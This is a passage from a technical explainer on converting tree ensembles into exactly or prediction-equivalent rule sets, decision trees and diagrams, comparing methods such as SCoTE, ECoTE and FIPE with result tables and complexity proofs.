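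Yan and colleagues tested both versions on five relational datasets with 12 relations to predict. Cora contains citations, and the task is to tell whether two entries refer to the same author, publication ("Same-Bib"), title or venue. WebKB covers university web pages, UW-CSE advisers and students, IMDB films, and ICML co-authors at a machine-learning conference. For each relation, the team trained 20 boosted trees and, separately, 20 larger bagged trees.

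They compared the results for boosting with a relabelling baseline in the style of Craven and Shavlik, which trains a single new tree on the ensemble's labels. The table gives the number of rules, with the average number of conditions per rule in brackets.

| Relation (boosting) | Paths in the 20 trees | SCoTE | ECoTE | Relabelled tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-Author | 99 | 18 (6.83) | 9 (4.33) | 5 (3.00) |
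| Same-Bib | 80 | 7 (2.86) | 7 (2.86) | 4 (2.00) |
| Same-Title | 80 | 30 (6.33) | 14 (3.86) | 4 (1.75) |
| Same-Venue | 100 | 238 (10.70) | 52 (6.23) | 5 (3.20) |
| Faculty | 129 | 96 (10.54) | 29 (4.93) | 8 (2.38) |
| Course-Prof | 175 | 36 (4.19) | 18 (2.78) | 9 (2.22) |
| Course-TA | 164 | 31 (5.35) | 12 (2.83) | 7 (3.71) |
| Advised-By | 157 | not finished | 103 (2.95) | 9 (2.22) |
| Worked-Under | 81 | 6 (2.00) | 5 (1.60) | 4 (1.50) |
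| Genre | 100 | 512 (4.50) | 9 (0.89) | 5 (0.80) |
| Female-Gender | 133 | 1,591 (5.32) | 13 (1.00) | 6 (1.67) |
| Co-Author | 259 | not finished | 3,972 (3.18) | 13 (1.46) |

"Not finished" means that SCoTE was still running after 10 hours. Where it did finish, it reduced at least 10¹² possible combinations to between 6 and 1,591 rules without changing any score. For Same-Venue, Genre and Female-Gender, however, SCoTE's exact list has more rules than the 20 trees have paths. ECoTE's list is shorter than the path count everywhere except Co-Author, where it is about 15 times longer.

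For Same-Bib, exactness costs nothing. Both versions end with seven rules and the same average length. Yan and colleagues print ECoTE's list, which in words is:

1. the two citations have the same title: 4.462
2. same venue and same author, and a word in the author entry also appears in a venue name: 2.684
3. same venue and same author: 2.667
4. same venue: 2.489
5. same author, and a word in the author entry also appears in a venue name: 0.158
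6. same author: 0.141
7. anything else: 0.198

The list is readable, and it shows that sharing only an author, oddly, gives a slightly lower score than matching none of the rules above. Preserving the scores also takes more rules than preserving the decisions. With any cut-off between 0.198 and 2.489, the rule "yes if the title or the venue is the same, otherwise no" gives the same decisions as the full list.

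Genre is close to the opposite extreme, with 512 exact rules from SCoTE and 9 rules from ECoTE. SCoTE's rules seem to correspond to the subsets of nine conditions. There are 2⁹ = 512 such subsets, and they contain 4.5 conditions on average, exactly the average length of SCoTE's rules. ECoTE's nine rules have eight conditions in total. Only a default rule can have no conditions, so the other eight must have one each.

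This is the pattern we would expect if the nine conditions were the nine possible values of one feature, such as film genre, and every example had exactly one of them. Yan and colleagues print neither list, so this is an inference from the totals. If it is right, 503 of SCoTE's 512 rules cover cases that can't occur, and adding a single background fact would remove them without any loss of exactness.

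The Co-Author ensemble has a related problem. Its tests mostly name particular values, and a condition on one value can't subsume a condition on another, so SCoTE finds little to delete. ECoTE does finish, but 3,972 rules are too many for a person to read. Yan and colleagues expect relational data to compress better than ordinary tables for this reason, and leave ordinary tables to future work. The lender's table is an ordinary table, so their results are little guide to how SCoTE would do on it.

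With bagging, the exact lists are mostly longer.

| Relation (bagging) | Paths in the 20 trees | SCoTE | ECoTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-Author | 66 | 51 (7.24) | 23 (4.96) |
| Same-Bib | 164 | 141 (12.86) | 40 (6.70) |
| Same-Title | 47 | 48 (7.21) | 15 (3.93) |
| Same-Venue | 95 | 492 (13.66) | 65 (6.22) |
| Faculty | 81 | 52 (6.52) | 29 (5.00) |
| Course-Prof | 100 | 45 (5.11) | 19 (2.89) |
| Course-TA | 50 | 16 (3.44) | 9 (2.56) |
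| Advised-By | 325 | not finished | 126 (2.42) |
| Worked-Under | 85 | 540 (8.79) | 42 (3.24) |
| Genre | 65 | 6,444 (8.73) | 11 (1.36) |
| Female-Gender | 132 | not finished | 18 (1.72) |
| Co-Author | 196 | not finished | 1,738 (2.99) |

In the Worked-Under row, the boosted and bagged ensembles both rank the test examples perfectly and have about the same number of paths, but SCoTE produces 6 rules for one and 540 for the other. The length of an exact list depends on the ensemble's behaviour on all possible inputs, including ones that never come up, so an easy prediction task does not guarantee a short list.

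### Performance on new data

Yan and colleagues measure performance on test data mainly by the area under the ROC curve, or ROC AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SCoTE matches the ensemble in every case it finished, as it must. With boosting, ECoTE also matches it to three decimals on seven of the 12 relations, including Genre, where it has 503 fewer rules than SCoTE. These are the other five, with the relabelled tree for comparison:

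| Relation (boosting) | Ensemble | ECoTE | Relabelled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-Venue | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.553 |
| Course-TA | 0.575 | 0.548 | 0.540 |
| Advised-By | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| Female-Gender | 0.655 | 0.657 | 0.626 |
| Co-Author | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.501 |

The losses are sizeable only on Course-TA and Co-Author. For Co-Author, there was no exact list to use instead. The exact list for Course-TA has 31 rules, which is still short enough to read, so there is little reason to accept ECoTE's 12-rule list. However, the Course-TA ensemble is itself a poor model, and its bagged counterpart scores 0.490, slightly worse than guessing.

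With bagging, six of the twelve relations show no change and four change by 0.001, including Advised-By, which falls from 0.987 to 0.986. The other two fall by 0.021, Female-Gender from 0.701 to 0.680 and Co-Author from 0.705 to 0.684.

ROC AUC can hide losses when true cases are rare. Yan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the highest-scored cases are true. This area falls under ECoTE from 0.155 to 0.110 for the bagged Co-Author model, a loss of more than a quarter, and from 0.439 to 0.374 for the boosted Course-TA model. Yan and colleagues describe ECoTE's scores as not significantly different from the ensemble's. That description fits most of the relations but not these two, and the tables give no margins of error.

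None of these figures measures how often the rules and the ensemble agree on individual inputs. Suppose a test set has two true cases, P and Q, and two false ones, M and N. One model ranks them P, M, Q, N from highest to lowest, and another ranks them Q, M, P, N. Both rankings put three of the four true-false pairs in the right order, so both models have an AUC of 0.75. But with a cut-off just below the top case, the first model accepts only P and the second accepts only Q.

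ECoTE can therefore disagree with the ensemble even when their AUCs are equal. Any difference in AUC proves that they scored some test examples differently, as on Female-Gender, where the AUC rose slightly from 0.655 for the ensemble to 0.657 for ECoTE. Fidelity on the test set would measure this disagreement directly, but Yan and colleagues do not report it.

The relabelled trees are the shortest, with 4 to 13 rules, and they usually perform worst. Their ROC AUC is below the ensemble's on every relation except Worked-Under, where all the methods reach 1.000. On Genre, the relabelled tree has five rules and an AUC of 0.419, while ECoTE has nine rules and the same AUC as the ensemble, 0.620. The relabelled tree scores slightly higher than ECoTE on one figure, the area under the precision-recall curve for Course-TA (0.384 against 0.374).

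Part of the gap may come from tree size. A larger relabelled tree might match the ensemble more closely, but the comparison includes only one tree per relation.

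## Why exact equivalence can need far more rules

SCoTE's exact lists were in some cases thousands of rules longer than ECoTE's. A better algorithm might have narrowed this gap, because SCoTE doesn't always find the shortest exact list. But for some ensembles, no algorithm can narrow it. Majority voting gives the simplest proof, because the ensemble is tiny and every exact rule set for it is enormous.

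### Counting the rules for a majority vote

The earlier vote with three one-question trees extends to any odd number of features. With 21 features, a yes takes at least 11 votes.

One exact rule set has a rule for each choice of 11 features, which requires all 11 to be yes. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 features out of 21. No exact set of "yes" rules can be smaller:

1. Take an input in which exactly 11 features are yes. The ensemble answers yes, so some rule must cover this input.
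2. That rule must name all 11 features. If it left one out, we could change that feature to no and the rule would still apply. But the input would then have only 10 yes votes, and the ensemble would answer no.
3. Take any other input with exactly 11 yes features. At least one of the first 11 features is no in this input, so the rule from step 2 can't cover it.
4. Each of the 352,716 inputs with exactly 11 yes features therefore needs its own rule.

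The same argument gives 3 rules for three features and 10 for five. Going from 21 features to 23 raises the number to 1,352,078. Listing the "no" rules instead doesn't help, because the vote treats the two answers alike. A decision list may be shorter, but its first line must still require at least 11 features to have the same answer, because no earlier line handles exceptions.

Under prediction equivalence, ECoTE's limit of one rule per training example also holds for rule sets, so we never need more than 1,000 rules for 1,000 examples. We can write a rule for each example for which the ensemble predicts yes, listing all 21 of its values, and let every other input default to no. If we write rules only for the less common prediction and make the other the default, 500 rules are enough. These rules would describe the ensemble poorly, since each only repeats one example, but the limit doesn't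 depend on the number of features.

### Cells and occupied cells

With numerical features, the possible cases are the cells between the trees' thresholds. If the trees use h different thresholds for a feature, they cut its range into h + 1 intervals, so Vidal and colleagues calculate the number of cells for p features as a product:

cells = (h₁ + 1) × (h₂ + 1) × … × (h_p + 1)

Suppose a lender's trees test income at 20, 30 and 50 and debt at 5 and 10, all in thousands. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 cells. The records contain six applicants:

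| Income | Debt | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | income up to 20, debt up to 5 |
| 18 | 4 | income up to 20, debt up to 5 |
| 25 | 7 | income 20 to 30, debt 5 to 10 |
| 40 | 8 | income 30 to 50, debt 5 to 10 |
| 45 | 12 | income 30 to 50, debt above 10 |
| 60 | 14 | income above 50, debt above 10 |

The first two applicants share a cell, so the six applicants occupy five of the twelve cells. If the trees also test time in the job at one threshold, the number of cells doubles to 24, but the six applicants can occupy at most six of them.

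Logical equivalence needs at most one rule per cell, and prediction equivalence needs at most one rule per occupied cell. The gap between these limits grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with four thresholds each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells, and 1,000 training examples occupy at most 1,000 of them, or about one in 10,000.

The number of exact rules is often well below the limit, because one rule can cover many cells. If the 21 voting trees had to be unanimous, the single rule "all 21 features are yes" would be exact, although there are 2,097,152 cells. *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025) gives an example from the well-known iris dataset. The forest has four trees with 11 tests in total, and its thresholds make 60 cells. Two questions reproduce the forest's answer in every cell. The forest classifies a flower as setosa if its petals are shorter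 than 2.5 centimetres. Otherwise, it classifies the flower as versicolor if the petals are narrower than 1.75 centimetres and as virginica if they are not.

### The smallest single tree

To find out how large exact versions of real forests are, we need an algorithm that finds the smallest one. Vidal and colleagues provide this for single trees. Their method relies on a simple fact about boxes of neighbouring cells, which they call regions. If the forest gives the same class throughout a region, a single leaf is enough. Otherwise the tree must begin with a test, which cuts the region in two, and each part then needs its own smallest tree:

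depth of region = 1 + the larger of the depths of its two parts

The algorithm tries the possible tests and keeps the one that gives the smallest depth. It finds the depth of each part a test creates in the same way, down to single cells if necessary. Different orders of tests often lead to the same region. For example, cutting on income and then debt can produce the same region as cutting on debt and then income. The algorithm therefore stores each region's depth and looks it up when that region comes up again, a technique called dynamic programming.

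The original two-tree lender, with its eight cells, shows the calculation. If the first test is "income at most 30", the cells that pass it are all refusals, so that part of the tree has depth 0. The other part needs a test on debt and then one on time in the job, so it has depth 2 and the whole tree has depth 3. Starting with debt or with time in the job also gives depth 3, but those trees have five leaves and the tree that starts with income has four, so a tree can have the minimum depth without having the fewest rules.

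When the algorithm minimises depth, it does not have to try every threshold, because a region needs a tree at least as deep as any smaller region inside it. Raising a feature's threshold enlarges the lower part and shrinks the upper part, so the depth needed for the lower part never decreases and the depth needed for the upper part never increases. The algorithm can therefore use binary search, discarding half of the remaining thresholds at each step. This shortcut does not work for minimising the number of leaves.

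Vidal and colleagues also prove that the smallest depth is at most the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. The proof attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. An input that reaches a leaf of the combined tree has passed through every original tree, so all the votes are known and the leaf can hold the majority class. Some forests reach this limit, including the two-tree lender, whose trees have depths of 2 and 1. The limit still allows a very large number of rules, since ten trees of depth 3 can require a depth of up to 30, and a tree that deep can have about a billion leaves.

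The smallest possible decision tree for majority voting over 21 features has 705,432 leaves. Every path that ends in yes is an exact rule, so the tree needs at least 352,716 such paths, and as many that end in no. A tree that tests the features in order and stops as soon as one answer has 11 votes has exactly this many leaves.

### Tree sizes on real data

Vidal and colleagues tested their algorithm on six datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten random forests, each on a different nine-tenths of the data. Every forest had ten trees with at most eight leaves each. They also used the training data to prune the exact trees. Pruning works upwards from the leaves and checks whether training examples reach both sides of each test. If no examples reach one side, it removes the test and keeps the other side. This doesn't change the predicted class of any training example, so the pruned tree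 is prediction equivalent to the forest on the training data.

The table gives the average number of leaves, for exact trees with the smallest depth and for exact trees with the fewest leaves.

| Dataset | Forest | Smallest depth | After pruning | Fewest leaves | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 890.1 | 23.1 |
| Rearrests (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 31.2 | 37.1 | 11.4 |
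| Credit risk (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 39.2 | 12.0 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 | 169.7 | 30.7 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 21.5 | 214.6 | 14.2 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 | 227.1 | 16.3 |

The columns for the fewest leaves better show how many extra leaves exact equivalence requires, because the depth version isn't designed to minimize leaves. On average, the exact tree has 227 leaves and the pruned tree has 16. The true gap could be wider, because pruning only removes tests and never rearranges them, so a smaller prediction-equivalent tree may exist.

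The averages combine two quite different groups of datasets. For rearrests, credit risk and pulsars, the exact tree has fewer leaves than the forest it replaces. For breast cancer it has almost 15 times as many, and individual runs range from 321 to 1,717 leaves. The first three datasets have 6,907 to 17,898 examples, and the other three have 210 to 768. In a separate test on parts of the credit data, Vidal and colleagues noticed that trees trained on more examples resemble each other more and use fewer distinct thresholds. Fewer thresholds mean fewer cells, which would explain the pattern in the table, although six datasets are too few to establish it.

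Pruning the trees with the fewest leaves lowered their average accuracy on new data only from 80.4% to 80.3%. Accuracy was unchanged to three decimals on four datasets, rose from 74.6% to 75.1% on diabetes, and fell from 95.3% to 94.3% on breast cancer. That fall means about seven more wrong answers among 683 patients, so the pruned trees must disagree with the forests on at least that many. Vidal and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements.

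They suggest that some of the pruned regions are impossible, such as those combining "male" and "pregnant", and that others are merely missing from the data. They leave open what these regions contribute to a forest's predictions on new inputs. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) warns that a single tree that matches an ensemble everywhere can grow too large to interpret. The breast-cancer tree, which has 890 leaves, is a fair example.

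### Which formats avoid the blow-up

A single tree can be much larger than an equivalent rule set. Suppose a lender has 20 requirements, such as proof of address and proof of income, and accepts either of two documents for each. Each of the 40 documents is a yes-or-no feature. The lender refuses anyone who lacks both documents for at least one requirement, so 20 rules, one per requirement, describe all refusals.

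Approval requires far more rules. An applicant can bring exactly one document for each requirement in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A rule that approves one of these combinations must name all 20 documents, or it would also approve someone with a requirement unmet, so each combination needs its own rule. Each path to approval in a decision tree is also an approval rule, so a single tree needs more than a million leaves.

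A decision diagram works like a decision tree, but its branches can rejoin, which avoids the repetition. For the documents, the diagram has a question about the first document for a requirement and, if that is missing, one about the second. A yes to either leads to the same next question, so 40 questions are enough. For the majority vote, the diagram needs only one question for each combination of yes and no counts so far. Each count can be anything from 0 to 10 before the vote is decided, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 questions.

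| Exact version | Majority of 21 | One document from each of 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | 21 trees | 39 trees |
| Rules for yes | 352,716 | 1,048,576 |
| Rules for no | 352,716 | 20 |
| Single tree | 705,432 leaves | more than 1,048,576 leaves |
| Decision diagram | 121 questions | 40 questions |

The ensemble for the documents has 39 trees. Twenty are small trees, one per requirement, and the other 19 always vote no. A majority is 20 votes, so the ensemble approves only if all 20 requirement trees vote yes.

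General results of this kind come from de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*. They compare 11 types of model and formula with yes-or-no features and ask which exact translations can always keep the size within a polynomial of the original, such as its square or cube. A translation that can't do this must blow up on some inputs. Their results for trees and rules are:

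- From a single tree to rules, for either class, the size stays small because each leaf gives one rule.
- From rules to a single tree, the size can blow up, as with the 20 refusal rules.
- From rules to a random forest, the size stays small.
- From a random forest to rules or to a single tree, the size can blow up, as with the majority vote.

Boosted trees share the last problem, since a random forest is a special case in which every tree has the same weight.

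*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves the result about forests and rules differently. It shows that a small forest can express any "and" of "ors", such as the lender's approval condition. The documents show that some "ands" of "ors" have no short equivalent "or" of "ands", so some small forests have no short equivalent rule set. The blow-up can therefore occur whenever a forest's answer depends on several alternatives at once, not only when votes are close.

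*Large Random Forests* (2019) builds a diagram from a whole forest. It starts with an empty diagram and adds one tree at a time, recording the votes at the end of each path as a word with one letter per tree. For 21 one-question trees, there are 2,097,152 possible words, but only 22 possible totals of yes votes and two possible classes. Branches can rejoin only where the remaining results are the same, so a diagram that records only totals or classes can be much smaller.

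A diagram's parts are harder to quote than stand-alone rules. To get such rules, a reader has to follow the paths from top to bottom, and the 121-question diagram still has 705,432 of them. The diagram therefore suits a program that checks the model better than a person who wants to read the reasons for a refusal.

Diagrams don't solve every case either. The usual kind tests features in a fixed order and never tests the same feature twice on a path. De Colnet and Marquis show that some random forests need exponential size even in decomposable negation normal form, a family of logic circuits that includes these diagrams and can be much more compact. Allowing repeated tests avoids the exponential size, because the diagram can evaluate the trees one after another while tracking the vote count. But the result is little more than the original forest with a vote counter, and many of its paths contain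 contradictory conditions.

Another way to avoid needing far more rules is to compress the forest into a smaller forest, as Emine and colleagues do when they remove most of a forest's trees without changing its decisions. Merging trees to get a smaller forest is harder. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) notes that combining n trees of size s into a single tree with "and" or "or" may require a size on the order of sⁿ. Its construction for general forests therefore allows a small number of classification errors, which keeps each tree's size polynomial.

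### Unseen patterns in neural-network circuits

Hardware designers meet the same problem when they turn neural networks into logic. Each unit in the networks of Nazemi and colleagues adds up weighted yes-or-no inputs, as in a vote, and switches on if the sum reaches a threshold. Their first network reads handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 100 units, so each unit in the second and third layers has 100 inputs. If all the weights were equal and the threshold were 50 yes inputs, an exact rule set for one unit would need about 10²⁹ rules. The 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 different input patterns, so a rule set that only has to match the unit on those images needs at most 60,000 rules.

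NullaNet treats all the other patterns as don't-cares and looks for a small "or" of "ands" for each unit. Converting the two layers raised accuracy on the 10,000 test images from 96.89% to 97.01%, a net gain of 12 images. In a second network, which scans the image with small filters, converting one layer lowered accuracy from 98.21% to 97.92%, a net loss of 29 images. Restricting the units to two output values had lowered accuracy by more than either conversion changed it, since comparable networks without this restriction reach 98.27% and 99.00%.

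To do the same work in parallel, 32-bit arithmetic would need about 97 times as many logic blocks as the converted layers in the first network, and about 60 times as many as those in the second. The other layers still use ordinary arithmetic, so the networks as a whole save 20% and 76% of their computation, respectively. Nazemi and colleagues compare their circuits with arithmetic, not with exact logic, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the don't-cares. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) lists the approximate results and the loss of accuracy from two-valued signals among NullaNet's limitations.

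ReducedLUT allows a more direct comparison because Cassidy and colleagues also ran the exact compression method it is based on. Both methods split each lookup table into smaller ones and find tables that they can rebuild from others by shifting binary digits. For example, shifting the table 8, 4, 12, 0 by two places gives 2, 1, 3, 0. If another table contains 2, 5, 3, 0 and the training data never use its second entry, ReducedLUT can change the 5 to a 1 and avoid storing that table.

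The next table gives the number of hardware tables in each circuit, with ReducedLUT set to allow the most changes. The last three columns give test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Uncompressed | Exact | Don't-cares | Original accuracy | With don't-cares | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets, small | 4,387 | 3,299 | 2,786 | 72.525 | 72.525 | 72.494 |
| Particle jets, large | 95,251 | 61,278 | 58,409 | 74.906 | 74.904 | 74.746 |
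| Handwritten digits | 53,548 | 51,831 | 47,484 | 95.760 | 95.750 | 95.417 |

Compared with exact compression, the don't-cares save another 16%, 5% and 8%, which is much less than the gaps between exact and prediction-equivalent rules. One likely reason is that most of the original tables have only 4,096 entries, so far fewer patterns can go unseen than with 100 inputs. Circuits can also reuse intermediate results, as decision diagrams do, so an exact circuit doesn't need a separate rule for every combination.

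ReducedLUT lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, or one digit image in 10,000. Filling the unseen entries with random values reduces the number of images classified correctly by 34, so new images do reach entries that the training images never used. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that values chosen for compression also tend to generalise well, in the spirit of Occam's razor. But ReducedLUT changes an unseen entry only where doing so helps it drop a table, whereas the random test replaces them all. ReducedLUT's smaller loss may come partly from making fewer changes.

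## Why exact equivalence takes longer to find and to check

Exact rules also take time to find, to check against the model, and to run on new inputs. Finding and checking usually happen once, while the rules may run millions of times, and rules that took hours to find can still be the fastest to run.

### Checking a list and checking everything

To check prediction equivalence, a program runs the model and the rules on every training input and checks whether their predictions match, so the time grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With 50,000 inputs and 100 trees of depth 6, running the ensemble takes at most 50,000 × 100 × 6 = 30 million comparisons, or about a second on an ordinary computer.

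Logical equivalence soon becomes impractical to check by trying every input. Forty yes-or-no features have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and each further feature doubles that number. A program can search for an input on which the model and the rules disagree without trying them all, and if it finds one, anyone can confirm the disagreement by running both on that input. But if the rules are equivalent to the model, no known method gives a short proof of this in every case.

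A question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a program can check quickly. "Do the rules differ from the model on any input?" is in NP because an input on which they differ is such evidence. The opposite question, "Do they agree on every input?", is in co-NP. For tree ensembles, this question is co-NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any other in co-NP. A method that always answered it quickly would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

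### Turning a logic puzzle into a forest

The proof uses 3-SAT, a puzzle about yes-or-no variables. The puzzle consists of clauses with three statements each, and at least one statement in every clause has to be true. The question is whether any choice of values satisfies all the clauses. Vidal and colleagues give an example with three clauses:

- x₁ or x₂ or x₃
- not x₁, or not x₂, or x₄
- x₁, or not x₃, or not x₄

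They turn the puzzle into a tree ensemble as follows:

1. For each clause, build a tree that asks about its three variables. Seven of its eight leaves vote yes, and the leaf where the clause fails votes no.
2. Add trees that always vote no, one fewer than there are clauses. Here that makes two.
3. Let the majority decide.

The forest has five trees, so it outputs yes only when at least three vote yes. Two trees always vote no, so all three clause trees have to vote yes. The forest therefore outputs yes on exactly the inputs that solve the puzzle. One solution is to make x₁ true and x₂ false, with any values for the other two variables.

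Suppose someone proposes to compress such a forest into the single rule "always no". This rule is logically equivalent to the forest only if the puzzle has no solution, so a fast equivalence check would be a fast way to find out whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. Building the forest is easy, since even 1,000 clauses need only 1,999 trees, none deeper than three. Prediction equivalence avoids this difficulty because it is checked only on the training examples. If none of them solves the puzzle, "always no" passes, whether or not a solution exists.

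Checking one rule is as hard as checking a whole set. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* proves that deciding whether a random forest outputs yes on every input that satisfies a given rule is co-NP-complete. The same decision is quick for a single tree, because a program only has to check whether the rule is compatible with any path that ends in no. In a forest, the program has to consider how paths from different trees combine.

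A program can check this with a SAT solver, software that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula has an extra variable for each tree, which can be true only if the tree votes no, and it requires more than half of these variables to be true. The solver looks for an input that satisfies this formula and meets the rule's conditions. With an odd number of trees, any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves there is none, the rule holds for every input.

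This hardness concerns the worst case, and small ensembles can be manageable. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) merges the forest into a single equivalent tree before analysing it, which is practical when there are few trees. Merging two trees with 50 leaves each gives at most 2,500 leaves, and merging three gives at most 125,000, which a computer can easily handle. The tool in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) also works through combinations of paths, but it discards those that no input can follow. In the experiments in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), smaller ensembles with shallower trees were easier to verify.

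Murtovi does most of the computation in advance by converting the ensemble into one equivalent graph. Users can then use that graph to answer later questions, including whether the model is equivalent to another one. This makes sense for someone with many questions, as long as the graph doesn't grow too large to build.

### Finding the shortest rules

Finding a short rule set is hard under both requirements, but harder for logical equivalence. For prediction equivalence, we label the training inputs with the model's answers and look for the shortest "or" of "ands" that fits them. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues place this problem in NP in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*. If someone claims that ten rules are enough, they can show us the rules, and we can check them in one pass over the examples.

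Those ten rules are hard to find. Each possible rule covers some of the "yes" examples, and we want the fewest rules that together cover them all. An obvious method is to keep choosing the rule that covers the most uncovered examples. Suppose one rule covers examples 1, 2 and 3, another covers 4, 5 and 6, and a third covers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method chooses the third rule first and then still needs the other two, which would have been enough on their own. Allender and colleagues credit Pitt and Valiant with the proof that finding the fewest rules is NP-hard. The same proof shows that even guaranteeing a rule set within a certain factor of the shortest is NP-hard, and that this factor grows as a power of the problem's size.

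For logical equivalence, the corresponding problem is to find the shortest "or" of "ands" that is equivalent to a given one. Umans (2001), in *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants*, proved that this problem is complete for the next level up. The difference between the levels shows in how one would state the claim:

- Examples: there are ten rules that match every answer on this list.
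- Equivalence: there are ten rules such that, for every possible input, they match the formula.

For exact equivalence, a program can't quickly check a proposed set of ten rules, because it has to rule out every input on which the rules and the model might differ. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Complexity Theory*, consider the opposite question of whether a formula is already as short as possible. It is if every shorter formula differs from it on at least one input. They see no obvious certificate for this, meaning evidence that a program could check quickly.

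A machine that answers any NP question instantly could find the shortest rules for a list of examples. For the equivalence problem, it could check each proposed rule set instantly, but as far as anyone knows, we would still have to search through the proposals. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) shows that the problem stays on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy even if we only want a rule set within a factor of about n^(1/3) of the shortest, where n is the size of the formula. For a formula with a million symbols, that factor is about 100.

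Random forests have the same difficulty. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* shows how to turn any "or" of "ands" into an equivalent forest in linear time, so a fast way to find the shortest rules for forests would also solve the problem that Umans studied. If we first write out the model's answer for every possible input, the problem is only in NP, as Allender and colleagues explain. But with 40 features, that list would have 1.1 trillion rows.

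Exact algorithms run into these limits. SCoTE was still running after ten hours on five of its 24 ensembles, even though it doesn't look for the shortest list. Vidal and colleagues' algorithm for finding the smallest single tree searches over regions of neighbouring cells. A feature with four thresholds has five intervals and 15 ways to choose a run of neighbouring ones, so ten such features make 15¹⁰ regions, or about 577 billion. The algorithm visits far fewer, but in tests on the credit data its running time still grew exponentially with the number of features. The number of trees mattered much less. More training examples made it faster, because the trees shared more thresholds.

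### FIPE's loop of counterexamples

The method that Emine and colleagues use to remove and reweight trees is called FIPE, short for "functionally identical pruning of ensembles". It reaches logical equivalence by solving the finite problem again and again. Its output is a smaller ensemble and not a rule set, so it doesn't give anyone a page of rules to read. It works like this:

1. Start with a finite set of inputs, for example the training data, and record the original model's class for each.
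2. A program called the pruner gives every tree a weight of zero or more. The weighted vote must produce the recorded class on every input in the set, with as few non-zero weights as possible. Trees with zero weight drop out.
3. A second program, the oracle, searches the whole feature space for inputs on which the smaller ensemble and the original give different classes.
4. If the oracle finds any, add them to the set and go back to step 2. If it proves that none exist, stop.

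If the set starts with the training data, the pruner's first result is prediction equivalent to the model. The oracle then tests whether that result is also logically equivalent. If it is not, the oracle supplies the inputs that the training data lacked.

The three-tree vote on A, B and C illustrates the loop. Adding a tree that always votes yes and one that always votes no gives a five-tree ensemble with the same answers, because the two added votes cancel out. A equals B in all four training inputs.

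| Round | Inputs in the set | Trees the pruner keeps | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | A | only A is yes; only B and C are yes |
| 2 | 6 | B | only B is yes; only A and C are yes |
| 3 | 8 | A, B and C, with equal weights | none |

In round 1, the pruner could equally have kept B. The new inputs then rule out whichever tree it kept. By round 3, only the original vote fits, and FIPE has removed the two trees that cancel out. This small example uses all eight possible inputs, but the method is useful for larger ensembles because a small selection is usually enough.

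The oracle searches by solving a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns specify one path through each tree, and constraints rule out combinations of paths that no input can follow. Another constraint makes the original ensemble predict a particular class, say "refuse". The solver then maximizes the difference between the smaller ensemble's score for "approve" and its score for "refuse". If the largest difference is above zero, the two ensembles disagree, and the centre of the corresponding cell is a counterexample. The oracle repeats this for every pair of classes. If no pair gives a positive difference, the result is certified for every input, not just those in the set.

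The oracle must still perform the co-NP-hard check, which can take the solver exponentially long. *Free Lunch in the Forest* proves that the loop always ends, but its upper limit on the number of rounds is the product of the trees' leaf counts. For 1,000 trees with two leaves each, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. In the experiments with 1,000 trees, the average number of oracle calls ranged from 4 to 204, depending on the dataset.

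The pruner's task is also hard, because it must decide whether to keep each tree. Emine and colleagues therefore offer a faster version that minimises the sum of the weights instead of the number of trees. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The pruned ensemble may not be the smallest possible, but it still matches the model on every input in the set, so the final certificate is just as strong.

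With 50 one-question trees, the faster version kept the same average number of trees as the exact version on 10 of 11 datasets, and on the other it kept 9.8 instead of 8.8. For Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, it cut the time from 4,475 seconds to 132. Its results are further from the minimum when the trees are deeper. With 50 gradient-boosted trees of depth 3 on the rearrest data, the faster version kept 27 trees after 48 seconds, while the exact version took 4,201 seconds to find the minimum of 15.

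### How small and how slow

The main experiments use AdaBoost, an early boosting method, with trees that split only once. The faster version of FIPE kept 79 of the 1,000 trees on average over the 11 datasets, with 100% fidelity. Emine and colleagues then had older pruning methods keep the same number of trees. Two of them, DREP and IC, agreed with the original ensemble on 85.7% and 82.9% of the test examples. Their accuracy was 80.7% and 79.0%, against 85.7% for FIPE and the original. A third, IMD, agreed on only 35%. Most of the datasets have two classes, where random guessing would agree about half the time, so IMD's result is weak evidence about pruning in general.

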